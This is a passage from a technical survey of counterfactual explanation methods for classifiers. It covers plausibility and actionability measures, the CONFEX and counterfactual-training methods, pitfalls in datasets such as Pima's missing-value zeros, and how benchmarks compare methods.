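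Suppose the data contain three low-risk patients, with glucose and BMI of (0.3, 0.4), (0.4, 0.7) and (−0.2, 0.1). The near-minimal counterfactual (0.59, 0.6) has an L1 distance of 0.49 from the first patient and 0.29 from the second, so with *k* = 2 its score is the average, 0.39. The equally valid (−3, 0.6) is 3.3 from the third patient and 3.5 from each of the others, so it scores 3.4. The three real patients score 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 when measured against each other, which puts the first counterfactual well within the normal range and the second far outside it.

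The local outlier factor (LOF) allows for the fact that some regions of the data are naturally sparser than others:

LOF(*x*′) = average lrd of the *k* nearest records ÷ lrd(*x*′)

The local reachability density, lrd, is 1 divided by the average distance to the *k* nearest records. For each neighbour, the average uses the neighbour's distance to its own *k*th nearest record if that is longer, which stops near-duplicates from producing enormous densities. *ElliCE* (2026) explains that a LOF above 1 means the counterfactual lies in a relatively sparse region. The scikit-learn library reverses the sign, so *ACE* (2025) keeps only counterfactuals that score above −1.5.

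A third measure is an autoencoder's reconstruction error, ‖*x*′ − AE(*x*′)‖². It works only if an autoencoder trained on real records reconstructs realistic records accurately and unrealistic ones badly.

The fourth is the log-density of the counterfactual under a model of the target class. A kernel density estimator, for example, places a bell curve on each real record and averages the curves' heights at *x*′. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 counterfactual methods on 18 datasets, instead used a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns a probability density from the data.

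The table shows all four measures for three valid counterfactuals. Like the one described earlier, the autoencoder rebuilds every patient as a point on the line where BMI is half of glucose. In this example, that is the nearest point on the line. The bell curves have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Glucose, BMI | Mean distance to two nearest | LOF | Reconstruction error | Log-density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
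| 0.59, 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.9 | 0.07 | −0.9 |
| −3, 0.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.5 | −17.7 |
| −6, −3 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 0 | −88.1 |

The last counterfactual has an impossible glucose of −60 mg/dl, but the autoencoder rebuilds it perfectly because it lies on the line. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) show that linear autoencoders can perfectly rebuild records far outside the data. They found similar failures in non-linear autoencoders in experiments on tables and images.

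The other measures depend on the training data being clean. Suppose a hospital's software records missing glucose readings as 0 mg/dl, which becomes −4 after standardizing. If the low-risk class contains a few dozen such records, a counterfactual with glucose of −4 can have close neighbours, a LOF near 1 and a high density. Altmeyer and colleagues' measure averages over a sample of the target class so that one odd neighbour cannot determine the score, but a large group of bad records would still affect it.

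A record can also be close to real ones and still be impossible. For example, if a counterfactual changes a man's number of pregnancies from 0 to 1 in a table with 20 columns, the other 19 still match a real person, so the distance may be small. Explicit rules catch this kind of error better than distances do. *FCx* (2026) reports both LOF and a feasibility score, which is the percentage of counterfactuals that satisfy a set of logical constraints on single features or pairs of features.

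Log-densities also depend on the units of measurement. Recording glucose in mmol/l instead of mg/dl raises every log-density by 2.9 without making any patient more plausible, so the values are comparable only within one table and one scaling. Theச choice of records that define the target class matters too. Furman and colleagues fitted their flow to records labelled by the classifier's own predictions, so patients whom the classifier wrongly labels low-risk help define a plausible low-risk patient.

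In one benchmark, Wachter's method and another that makes small changes found counterfactuals close to the original input, but these could fall in low-density regions. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which use generative models, found counterfactuals in high-density regions. PPCEF uses a normalizing flow in its search, so a density test based on a flow favours it.

### When the scores favour the wrong counterfactual

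A counterfactual that barely differs from a training record is close to real data whether or not it is plausible. Suppose the training data include a high-risk patient with glucose of 0.61 and BMI of 0.6. Lowering her glucose to 0.59 changes the predicted class to low-risk, and the resulting counterfactual is only 0.02 from her own record. Measuring distance only to low-risk records avoids this problem, since the nearest one is 0.29 away. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists several such class-restricted measures in its online survey of evaluation methods.

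Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, found that more elaborate measures can also reward tiny changes. They compared three methods on images: Wachter's gradient search, the prototype-guided search of Van Looveren and Klaise, and a generative method that makes larger but more realistic changes. These are the results for handwritten digits, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and for photographs of faces:

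| Measure | Digits: gradient | Digits: prototype | Digits: generative | Faces: gradient | Faces: prototype | Faces: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IM1 (lower is better) | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 100 × IM2 (lower) | 2.46 | 1.94 | 1.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| FID (lower) | 24.9 | 173.8 | 37.9 | 205.6 | 484.1 | 98.4 |
| Second classifier agrees (higher) | 48% | 39% | 92% | 83% | 33% | 90% |

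IM1 divides the counterfactual's reconstruction error under an autoencoder trained on the target class by its error under one trained on the original class. IM2 takes the difference between the counterfactual's reconstructions from the target-class autoencoder and from one trained on all classes, and divides it by the total size of the counterfactual's values. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the counterfactuals as a group with real images, using the averages and covariances of a network's internal features.

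On the digits, the gradient method had the best FID score, although people would struggle to recognise the target digit in its images. On the faces, the generative method had the best FID score, but IM1 and IM2 were nearly the same for all three methods, with the gradient method slightly ahead. Agreement with a second classifier ranked the expected method first on both datasets, though that check has the problems described earlier. The generative method was also used to explain a different network from the other two, so the table is better evidence about the measures than about the methods.

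In one case, an almost entirely black image had a better IM2 score than a legible eight, probably because an image with little in it is easy to reconstruct. A counterfactual that sets most columns of a table to their averages might score well for the same reason. Changing the pixel range to −0.5 to 0.5 lowered the generative method's IM2 from 1.47 to 0.17 and the prototype method's from 1.94 to 0.53. Comparing 0.53 from one paper with 1.47 from another would therefore wrongly favor the prototype method, which scores worse than the generative method when both use the same range.

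Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Does Target Class Matter?*, tested five methods on nine networks that classify digits or small photographs, using 100 images and every possible target class. They added Moran's I, a statistic from geography that measures whether neighbouring pixels have similar values:

*I* = (*n*/*W*) × Σ *w*_ij (*x*_i − *x̄*)(*x*_j − *x̄*) / Σ (*x*_i − *x̄*)²

Here *n* is the number of pixels, *w*_ij is 1 for adjacent pixels and 0 otherwise, and *W* is the sum of these weights. Smooth images score close to 1, random noise close to 0 and patterns of alternating pixels below 0. When the methods turned a seven into a three, the prototype method left a checkerboard pattern in one corner. Its image scored 0.451, compared with 0.723 for the original.

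When scores were averaged over all the digits, the prototype method ranked as the most plausible of the five by IM1, but the least plausible by both Moran's I and similarity to real images of the target class. Across 22,877 counterfactual digits, the correlation between IM1 and similarity was 0.014. The correlation between Moran's I and similarity was higher, at 0.262, but still weak.

Moran's I can miss differences between methods because an image that hardly changes stays as smooth as the original. On the digits, the method based on Wachter's scored 0.68, almost the same as the 0.69 to 0.70 of the three methods that use a generative model. The statistic also does not apply to ordinary tables, whose columns have no natural neighbours.

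The choice of target also affects the averages. PIECE, one of the generative methods, succeeded in 57% of attempts to turn a four into a nine but only 9% of attempts to turn a seven into a six. Overall, it reached 27% of digit targets, and its plausibility scores cover only those successes. As with average distances, leaving out failures can make a method that fails on difficult cases look better than it is.

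### Changes a person could make

A 35-year-old version of a 60-year-old patient is perfectly plausible, but she cannot become 35. The opposite also happens. A loan applicant could open forty bank accounts this month, although no real customer has so many. A search therefore needs separate rules for actionability:

| Type of feature | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable | Place of birth | The value stays the same |
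| One-way | Age, number of pregnancies | The value can only rise |
| Limited | Glucose over the next three months | The value stays within a set range |
| Linked | Degree and age | A higher degree adds the years of study to age |

A gradient search can enforce the first three rules by setting a fixed feature's slope to zero and moving any forbidden value back into the permitted range. A solver can include all four as constraints. Alternatively, the software can search without the rules and then filter out the counterfactuals that break any of them.

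Filtering counterfactuals after the search is easier than including the limits in the search, but it can miss better answers. Suppose the patient's glucose can fall by at most 0.5, from 1.2 to 0.7, and a search without this limit returns (0.59, 0.6), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.9, 0). The filter keeps only (0.9, 0), which requires a total change of 0.9. A search that includes the limit would find (0.7, 0.44), which is also low-risk and requires a total change of only 0.66. Even if the filter removes every candidate, the patient may still have options.

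Sometimes the patient has no change she can make. If her glucose could not change, the model would not classify her as low-risk at any BMI, and the software should tell her so. *Fair Recourse for All* adds that this can be unfair between groups if the smallest change for members of one group tends to involve age or educational background, while others get advice they can use.

The right rules also depend on what the explanation is for. Fixing race at its actual value makes sense when the explanation is meant as advice, but it removes the counterfactual that would show a rejected applicant that race affected the decision. Even a rule that only lets age increase may be too loose for advice, since the software could still recommend waiting 20 years.

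### Causal links

Changing one feature in real life often changes others, but an ordinary counterfactual holds every other feature at its current value. Causal methods use a model of how features affect one another to calculate the consequences of the person's action before querying the classifier.

Accounting for the effect of weight on glucose can reverse the conclusion about the small network's patient. Suppose, for illustration, that lowering BMI by one standard deviation lowers glucose by half a standard deviation. Each standard deviation of BMI she loses then lowers her score by 2 directly and by another 1.5 through glucose, so she reaches the boundary after losing 1.8 / 3.5, or about 0.51 standard deviations. Losing weight alone would then work, although it cannot work with glucose held fixed.

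The answer depends heavily on the causal estimate. If losing one unit of BMI lowered her glucose by only 0.1, she would have to lower her BMI by 2 standard deviations, because the second hidden unit switches off before she reaches the boundary. Few organisations know such effects accurately for every pair of columns in their data.

Wachter and colleagues didn't use a causal model, partly because they thought it extremely challenging to build one that correctly relates, for example, pregnancies, age and BMI, and then to explain it to a lay audience. Their other reason was that people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their records, and a typing error in one column doesn't change the others. If a bank has mistyped an applicant's income, she needs to know what the model would have predicted with her real income and everything else unchanged.

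Both arguments work well for understanding or contesting a decision. They are weaker for helping people get a better result next time, the third purpose Wachter and colleagues gave counterfactuals, because that result depends on what happens when someone acts. Wachter and colleagues accepted that a causal model could help experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment to move a patient out of a risk group.

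### A realistic counterfactual can hide a strange model

The small network predicts low risk for a patient with 30 mg/dl of glucose, which a developer would want to know. A plausibility filter discards the counterfactual (−3, 0.6) and returns something like (0.5, 0.6). The returned counterfactual is true of the network, but if every explanation passes through the filter, nobody will discover the network's error at low glucose.

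Altmeyer and colleagues trace the conflict to methods that use a separate model of the data. In these methods, the second model, rather than the classifier, learns what realistic cases look like, so the counterfactuals can look sensible even if the classifier has learned something absurd. Their own method, ECCCo, is meant to produce counterfactuals that are only as plausible as the classifier permits. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) makes a similar criticism of image methods that use generative models for realism.

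A counterfactual that stays close to the data can still be an unrepresentative explanation. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) points out that a search confined to realistic images can still exploit a small irregularity in the classifier. For example, if a network's predicted risk dipped below 0.5 only for glucose between 0.80 and 0.81, a counterfactual in that range could be valid, close to the original input and realistic, yet misleading about the effect of glucose in general.

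A developer looking for faults should therefore search both with and without plausibility constraints and compare the results. A patient who wants advice needs the results of the constrained search. Two newer methods try to reduce the conflict. One uses the data to decide where the classifier is reliable, and the other retrains the classifier.

### CONFEX: searching where predictions are reliable

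*CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) bases its search on conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's output into a set of possible labels. It needs calibration data, or cases with known outcomes that the classifier didn't train on. Each case gets a number for how strongly the classifier favours a label other than the true one. In the small network, that number is the score *z* for a truly low-risk patient and −*z* for a truly high-risk one. For 90% coverage, the method takes roughly the 90th percentile of these numbers, *q*, and gives a new patient every label whose number is no higher than *q*.

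Suppose *q* is 0.3. A patient with a score of −0.1 gets both labels, because the prediction is too uncertain to rule either out. Only a score below −0.3 gives "low" by itself. CONFEX accepts a counterfactual only if the target class is the sole label in its set, so this patient's glucose would have to fall to just below 0.5 instead of 0.59.

The set contains the true label at least 90% of the time for new patients from the same source as the calibration patients. A counterfactual doesn't come from that source, because a search picks it. The point (−3, 0.6) has a score of −1 and passes easily, although there may be no real patients near it.

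CONFEX therefore calculates *q* separately for each neighbourhood, using only nearby calibration cases plus one imaginary case with an infinite score. At 90% coverage, a candidate with fewer than nine real neighbours gets an infinite *q*, so its prediction set contains both labels and CONFEX rejects it. This method is slow, so the practical version, CONFEX-Tree, divides the calibration data into small boxes in advance and stores one *q* per box. An exact solver then finds the closest acceptable counterfactual.

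Bilkhoo and colleagues tested CONFEX on four tabular datasets, using neural networks and random forests. These are the neural network results for two of the datasets. The plausibility score is based on the local outlier factor (LOF), and higher is better.

| Method | Housing: distance | Housing: plausibility | German credit: distance | German credit: plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest valid, by exact solver | 0.02 | 0.38 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
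| Wachter | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| ECCCo | 0.35 | −0.61 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| CONFEX with one global *q* | 0.03 | 0.36 | 1.83 | 0.23 |
| CONFEX-Tree | 0.21 | 0.72 | 2.58 | 1.00 |

The global *q* did not improve plausibility, while the local one improved it considerably. But on the housing data, the local *q* gave a counterfactual about ten times as far away as the closest valid one. On German credit, Wachter's method and ECCCo seem to beat the minimum distance only because 16% and 21% of their counterfactuals, respectively, were invalid. The comparison also favours CONFEX-Tree, because the table gives its results for whichever neighbourhood size produced the best plausibility.

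The formal guarantee covers everyone in a box taken together, but the search uses only points whose set contains a single label, and those labels can be wrong more often than the guarantee suggests. Suppose 20% of the people in a box get a single label and the rest get both. Sets with both labels are never wrong, so half of the single labels could be wrong and the box would still reach 90% coverage. Bilkhoo and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by choosing real test cases the way CONFEX chooses counterfactuals. Coverage was at or near the target for small neighbourhoods and fell short for larger ones. With a 99% target, small neighbourhoods produced no acceptable cases.

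### Counterfactual training: changing the model

In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) take the view that a model should be trained so that its counterfactuals are plausible. During training, their method repeatedly searches for counterfactuals to the network's current predictions. It pairs each finished counterfactual with a real case from the target class, then adjusts the weights to raise the network's score for the real case and lower it for the counterfactual. Over time, unrealistic inputs should stop getting high scores. The method also uses counterfactuals from early in the search, which have changed only slightly, as adversarial examples that the network must learn to classify correctly.

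To protect an immutable feature such as age, the method sets the real case's age equal to the counterfactual's before comparing them. The network then gets no benefit from making age realistic and has to rely more on the other features. This has been proved to lower the relative sensitivity to the protected feature, but the proof covers only linear classifiers and makes strong assumptions about the data.

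The experiments compared networks trained with and without the method on nine datasets. The largest reduction in implausibility, which the paper's introduction gives as "up to 90%", comes from artificial data arranged in circles. On the four real tables, the results were more modest:

| Table | Average distance from the target class | Distance to a valid counterfactual with age protected | Validity without protected features |
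|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | No significant change | No significant change | 99% to 68% |
| California housing | 11% lower | 44% lower | 100% to 100% |
| Credit default | 10% lower | 18% higher | 100% to 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% lower | 66% lower | 100% to 94% |

Gains on these tables were larger, at 25% to 63%, on a second measure that compares the counterfactuals as a group with real cases. The plausibility results cover only valid counterfactuals, so 28% of cases in the credit-default data dropped out after the new training. If those were the difficult cases, part of the improvement comes from leaving them out. The housing result is more convincing because validity stayed at 100%.

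Altmeyer and colleagues argue that lower validity is not a flaw, because the training removes counterfactuals that require only small changes but are unrealistic, and a longer search can find more valid ones. This argument is reasonable for adversarial examples, but an applicant who gets no counterfactual still has to wait for the longer search. Accuracy on ordinary test data changed little except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. Resistance to adversarial attacks improved throughout.

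The method worked best when ECCCo generated the counterfactuals during training. REVISE, which uses a separate generative model, brought smaller gains and was more likely to make plausibility worse. This fits the concern about separate models of the data, because counterfactuals that look realistic due to a second model contain little information about the network's faults.

Counterfactual training can't help an auditor explain a model already in service, because it replaces that model with another. Protecting age also doesn't stop the new model from using a proxy for it, such as years of employment. And a model's owner could misuse the method to make the model rely instead on features such as education, which disadvantaged applicants may find harder to change.

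## Choosing test data and comparing methods

Most of the experiments described so far used the same few public tabular datasets on incomes, loans, reoffending and disease. These datasets are free, and a laptop can train a small network on one in minutes. They also suit research on explanations because their columns have names, so readers can understand an explanation that mentions glucose or age. Distances between rows are easy to compute once someone has chosen a scale. If a dataset has few columns, researchers can even query the model on every permitted row and find the nearest counterfactual with certainty, as in the heart-disease test of language models.

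Exhaustive checking quickly becomes impossible as features are added, though. That test's grid had only four features, but a grid with eight features and 20 values for each would have 25.6 billion rows.

Researchers have also kept their tests narrow for convenience. Mazzine and Martens (2021), in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, compared ten counterfactual algorithms and noted that each had been tested on one to four datasets in the paper that introduced it.

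### Six familiar tables

| Dataset | Rows | Features | What the model predicts | A fault that affects explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 48,842 | 14 | Income above $50,000 in 1994 US census data | Two columns both record education, so a counterfactual can change one and leave the other |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | Good or bad credit risk | One column combines sex with marital status, so a change to one can change the other |
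| COMPAS | 7,214 | 11 | Reoffending within two years | The outcome reflects arrests, not offences, so it includes any racial bias in policing |
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 8 | Diabetes | Zeros stand for missing values in several columns |
| UCI Heart Disease (Cleveland) | 303 | 13 | Heart disease | Doctors had referred every patient for a heart scan, so ordinary healthy people are absent |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | 569 | 30 | Malignant or benign tumour | The 30 columns describe only ten properties of the cells, and some nearly determine others, such as radius and area |

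Studies that name the same table may have used different data. Mazzine and Martens used 14 features of the Adult table, Mothilal and Tan used eight, and Moreira, Chou and colleagues used 12 in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI* (2022). German Credit has 1,000 rows in most studies but 511 in Mazzine and Martens' list. The "Diabetes" table in the benchmark by Furman and colleagues is a different table from Pima. It has 442 rows, and the model predicts a continuous number instead of a class.

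Small datasets also make it hard to tell similar methods apart. A test set is commonly a fifth of the data, which for the Pima dataset is 154 women. If a method finds valid counterfactuals for 90% of them, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, so a lead of two or three points over another method could easily be due to chance.

### Pima and the missing insulin values

The Pima table describes women of Pima heritage by eight features, including age, BMI, number of pregnancies and blood insulin two hours into a glucose test. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network on it, much like the one they used for law students, and asked what changes would bring a woman's risk score to 0.5. For the first woman, the answer was a two-hour serum insulin of 154.3, which gave a score of 0.51. For the second, it was an insulin of 169.5, and for the third, a plasma glucose of 158.3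 and an insulin of 160.5. The paper doesn't give the women's actual values, so readers can't tell how far or in which direction each value had to move.

The starting values matter because nearly half the insulin values in this table are missing and recorded as 0. In the public data file, 374 of the 768 women have an insulin value of 0, and the next lowest value is 14. The file also contains 35 blood pressures and 11 BMIs of 0. Nobody can have a BMI of 0, so those zeros must mark missing values, and the insulin zeros evidently do too.

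If the first woman was one of the 374, her counterfactual means "if someone had measured your insulin and found 154.3, your score would have been 0.51". Nothing about her body would have to differ. We can't tell from Wachter and colleagues' results whether she was one of them.

The zeros affect the search even for women with real measurements, because Wachter and colleagues' distance divides each change by the column's MAD. For insulin, the MAD is 30.5 with the zeros included and between 49 and 65 without them. With the zeros, a change of 100 units therefore adds 3.3 to the distance instead of 1.5 to 2, which pushes the search towards changing other features.

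LIME's default bins, which are split at the quartiles, have a different problem. For insulin the quartiles are 0, 30.5 and about 127, so the lowest bin contains all 374 zeros and the second contains only ten women. For a woman with no measurement, the bar chart will show a coefficient for "insulin ≤ 0". This coefficient compares the network's average prediction for women without a measurement with its average for women who have one, but a clinician would probably read it as the effect of very low insulin.

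Limiting each feature to the range of the training data, as Wachter and colleagues did, doesn't remove these errors. The range for BMI starts at 0, so the limit would permit an impossible value. The upper limits can also permit implausible values. Moreira and colleagues explained a decision tree's prediction for a 34-year-old woman with a BMI of 34 and seven pregnancies. Their version of Wachter's method produced the explanation that she would not have diabetes if she were 81, with a BMI of 67 and 17 pregnancies. Each of these is the highest value in its column of the table, so the limit would permit it.

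Researchers testing on Pima should mark zeros that stand for missing measurements as missing before training. They can then drop the women without an insulin measurement, which leaves 394, or fill in estimates and add a column recording which values are estimated. If they use estimates, the counterfactual search should not change the estimated insulin values, and the results for those women should be reported in a separate row.

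### What hospital records add

Small, clean datasets can hide a method's weaknesses. Mothilal and Tan also tested explanations on emergency-department records with 222 features: 13 measures of how ill the patient was on arrival, nine demographic details and 200 yes-or-no columns for the patient's complaints. The classifier was a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, trained on about 252,000 records to predict hospital admission. Its AUC was 0.87, which means that in 87% of pairs of one admitted patient and one who wasn't admitted, it gave the admitted patient the higher score.

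When Mothilal and Tan asked DiCE for one counterfactual per patient in the hospital data, it always found a valid one. When they asked for eight, only 68% of the requested counterfactuals were valid and distinct. DiCE scored close to 100% at eight on Adult and German Credit, so testing on only those two datasets would not have revealed the problem. Mothilal and Tan concluded that diverse counterfactuals are harder to find in the hospital data. Its 200 yes-or-no columns may be part of the reason, because DiCE's final rounding of categories can undo the change of class.

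LIME's and SHAP's average scores were strongly correlated on the eight-feature tables but almost uncorrelated here. SHAP gave most of the complaint columns weights close to zero, while LIME gave them a wide range of weights. KernelSHAP's default settings may explain some of this difference, because they remove many small weights when there are too many feature combinations to sample well.

LIME's ranking also failed in one respect, because changing only its third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing only its first or second. For about 26% of patients, the third-ranked feature was the Emergency Severity Index, a rating that the triage nurse assigns. A counterfactual that changes this rating is useful to a developer because it shows that the network relies on the nurse's judgement, but a doctor learns very little from it about what in the patient's condition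 would have to be different.

Some hospital test results, such as haemoglobin and haematocrit, also rise and fall together. A counterfactual search that lowers one but not the other therefore produces an unlikely blood sample. An attribution method such as LIME can divide importance between the two in many ways without changing how well it fits the network's predictions.

The triage table has one snapshot per visit, but ward records, like those in Brown and colleagues' study of deteriorating patients, contain many readings for each patient. Networks often receive summaries of these readings. Suppose a patient's last three glucose readings were 140, 150 and 160 mg/dl, and the network receives the latest (160), the mean (150) and the maximum (160). A counterfactual that lowers only the latest reading to 130 describes an impossible record, because that change would also lower the mean to 140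 and the maximum to 150.

Repeated readings of the same patient can also make a method look better than it is. If a patient's nine o'clock record is in the training data and her ten o'clock record is in the test data, the real record closest to her counterfactual may be her own from an hour earlier, which would give the counterfactual an excellent plausibility score. Splitting the data by patient instead of by row prevents this.

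### Setting up a fair comparison

All the methods should explain the same trained model on the same cases. This is hard when the methods use different software. Kareem and colleagues had to build two versions of their image networks because some methods needed PyTorch and others needed Keras, and the accuracy of the two versions differed by up to 5.3 percentage points. They converted one network from a shared file instead of training it twice. On that network, the method based on Wachter's failed in almost every case, although it worked on the other networks.

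The report should include the model's performance. Brughmans and Martens gave the AUC of every model they explained, and for the neural networks it ranged from 0.64 on a dataset about contraceptive choice to 0.999 on a chemistry dataset. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a network at 0.64 has learned little. If its counterfactuals look strange, the cause may be the network rather than the method.

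Comparing a complicated method with a simple baseline shows whether the added complexity is worthwhile. For counterfactuals, the simplest baseline is the nearest real case that the model puts in the other class. In Brughmans and Martens' tests, this baseline did better than the optimized methods on closeness to real records. Its counterfactuals for the neural networks also worked on a random forest trained on the same data in 86% of cases, compared with 55% for the version of NICE that minimizes the number of changes. However, it did badly on distance from the original input, and reducing that distance is the reason to optimize.

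Failures to return an answer need to count against a method. Mazzine and Martens ranked the algorithms separately for every case and gave last place to any that failed. Two of the algorithms they tested on tables that mix numbers and categories were SEDC, which replaces values with column averages, and CADEX, a gradient method adapted from adversarial attacks. A "realistic" counterfactual had to satisfy basic rules, such as having exactly one value for each categorical column.

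| | CADEX | SEDC |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a valid counterfactual | 80% | 86% |
| Cases with a valid and realistic one | 60% | 11% |
| Features changed, when valid and realistic | 43% | 3% |
| Average Euclidean distance, when valid and realistic | 11.25 | 2.19 |

The last two rows, where SEDC looks far better, cover only 114 of its 1,000 cases and 597 of CADEX's. When failures were ranked last, CADEX came first on every measure of quality. But that ranking doesn't show how many features a counterfactual changes, and one that changes 43% of them is hard to use. A report should therefore give both the coverage and the averages.

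The choice of target class can change the result as much as the choice of method. In Kareem and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, PIECE had a 27% success rate and the prototype method had 67%. These rates rose to 79% and 100% when one success per image was enough. With two classes, the equivalent is to test both directions. On a table of motor faults, LORE, which uses a genetic algorithm, took an average of 66 seconds to move a case from the common class to the rare one and 298 seconds for the reverse.

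Comparisons should report the spread of scores as well as the average. PIECE's average IM1 score on the digits was 3.03 with a standard deviation of 10.57, so a few very poor images probably account for much of the average. The prototype method averaged 1.08 with a standard deviation of 0.73. Random variation between runs of the same method also matters. When Mazzine and Martens ran the prototype method twice on the same cases from mixed tables, it returned the same counterfactual only 24% of the time.

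The last precaution is to avoid scoring a method on the quantity it optimises. One version of NICE minimises an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Brughmans and Martens warned that this measure would favour it, so they added two other tests of plausibility. For the random forests, that version ranked first on reconstruction error but did worse than the unmodified nearest neighbour on distance to real records.

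### What the benchmarks found

Mazzine and Martens ran their ten algorithms on 22 tables and 3,925 cases. If any change of class counted as a success, CADEX had the best coverage, at 90%. Growing Spheres, which tries random points at increasing distances from the original, had by far the shortest average distance, at 0.75 compared with 4.3 for CADEX.

They then required the counterfactuals to be realistic. Each category had to have exactly one value, each number had to lie within the range of the data, and in three tables certain columns had to agree with each other, such as the radius and area of cells in the breast-cancer table. CADEX's coverage fell to 66%, and no other algorithm exceeded 33%. The short distances for Growing Spheres had been misleading, since 77% of its counterfactuals failed these requirements. This was largely because it treats categories as ordinary numbers, so it can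 return someone who is partly married.

Even 66% is too high, because the rules are so basic that the 81-year-old with 17 pregnancies would pass them. But every algorithm ran with its default settings, and some might do better after tuning.

Moreira and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion from their five tables that evaluation results mean nothing unless the search guarantees plausibility. By plausibility they mainly meant leaving features such as age and gender unchanged, which is closer to actionability. In their Pima example, the Growing Spheres counterfactual was that the woman would not have diabetes if she were 39 instead of 34. DiCE, with her age and pregnancies fixed, instead reduced her skin-fold thickness from 33 to 9.9. Growing Spheres had the better average distance on this table, but it could change features that DiCE had to keep fixed.

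That is a good reason to give every method the same constraints, but distances are still comparable if all the methods may change age. The counterfactual with an age of 39 is also useful to a developer, because it exposes a branch of the tree on which a higher age changes the prediction from diabetes to no diabetes.

On the breast-cancer table, this study's version of Wachter's method had the same average L1 distance, 24.84, for the decision tree, the random forest and the neural network. A search that responds to the model would be very unlikely to give the same figure for three such different models. The study's version also changed all eight features on Pima, whereas the examples published by Wachter and colleagues changed one or two. Its low scores may therefore be due more to the software or its settings than to the method.

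Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *RecourseBench*, address this problem directly. Their benchmark includes 27 methods, and they check each one against the claims in its original paper before comparing it with the others. They first record whether the original code and data are available, since a failure to match the published numbers means less when the code had to be rewritten. Then they extract the paper's main claims and rerun the experiments behind them. For single numbers, they measure the disagreement between the original and the new result as

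CV\* = (1 + 1/(4*n*)) × *s*\* / |*m*|

where *n* is the number of results, *m* is their mean and *s*\* is their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. If a paper reports a validity of 0.90 and the rerun gives 0.80, CV\* is about 0.1. Identical results give 0. Ahmed and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks had no systematic check of this kind. Passing it shows that the benchmark is running the method its inventors described. It can't show that the inventors chose a fair test.

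Furman and colleagues compared 14 methods on 18 datasets with fixed data splits, models and preprocessing, and repeated the evaluation on five different splits. No method was best overall. DiCE changed the fewest features, and CADEX stayed closest to the original input but had only moderate validity on mixed tables. CCHVAE, which searches a latent space, was the fastest of the main group of methods that explain single cases, averaging 11.7 seconds. The prototype method took 474 seconds. It was also the slowest in tests by Moreira and colleagues and by Brughmans and Martens, so its slowness is one of the few results consistent across several benchmarks.

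The same benchmark tested AReS, which seeks a single fixed change for a whole population, and GLANCE, which can use separate rules for subgroups. AReS produced valid counterfactuals for only 17% of the cases in the Adult table, while GLANCE had much higher validity. Both methods produce rules for many people, whereas a local explanation covers a single prediction, so even a subgroup rule may describe the model's behaviour poorly for one person.

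Furman and colleagues explained only cases outside one chosen target class, and in tabular datasets with several classes, they used only one pair of classes. Their main results average over logistic regression and neural networks, so they don't show whether the methods would rank the same for neural networks alone.

### From trees and small networks to large ones

Moreira and colleagues' results suggest that the type of model makes a significant difference to the counterfactuals, although they concluded that it does not. This table shows the average number of features that two methods changed.

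| Method and table | Decision tree | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres, breast cancer (30 features) | 1.7 | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| Growing Spheres, Pima (8 features) | 1.3 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| DiCE, breast cancer | 2.4 | 7.4 | 2.5 |
| DiCE, Pima | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

On the tree, Growing Spheres changed fewer features than DiCE. On the network, it changed nearly five times as many on the breast-cancer table and three times as many on Pima. Someone who chose the method for its short explanations after testing it on a tree would get long ones from a network. The study used only 20 cases per table, but a gap between 1.7 and 12.1 features is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap is also to be expected, because a tree switches class when one feature crosses a threshold, whereas a network's output usually depends a little on many features.

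The networks in these benchmarks are small. Mazzine and Martens used one hidden layer with at most 2n + 1 units for n inputs, so a table with eight numerical columns would get at most 17 units. The hospital network, one of the largest here, has roughly 100,000 weights, while large language models have billions. Size and depth change the search for counterfactuals. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, exact solvers certified the nearest counterfactual far less often on deeper networks.

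Faults in the data affect any model trained on it. A zero that means "not measured" will distort explanations of a large network as easily as those of a decision tree, and a method that returns fractional categories will return them for both. Distances, running times and method rankings transfer much less reliably from one model to another. For a large network, a published ranking is useful as a shortlist, but the final choice should come from running two or three of the listed methods, plus the nearest real case, on a few hundred inputs to that network.

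## Testing explanations with lay readers and clinicians

A counterfactual method can do well in every benchmark and still produce explanations that people misread, but the researchers who develop these methods seldom check for this. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski et al., 2025) cites a 2021 survey of 100 counterfactual methods, which found that researchers had tested only about 21% of them on people. Only seven of the papers used such tests to compare one method with another.

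The survey also criticizes the standard metrics for relying on intuition. For example, a house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a house with two rooms, but a counterfactual about it means nothing to a buyer. Researchers had also assumed that people prefer counterfactuals with the fewest possible changes. When one research group varied the number of changes, participants rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much higher than those with one.

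### What a test with people can measure

The question "Does the explanation work?" can mean at least four things. The table shows what each one means for someone who has read the attribution "glucose 3, BMI 2" for the small network's patient.

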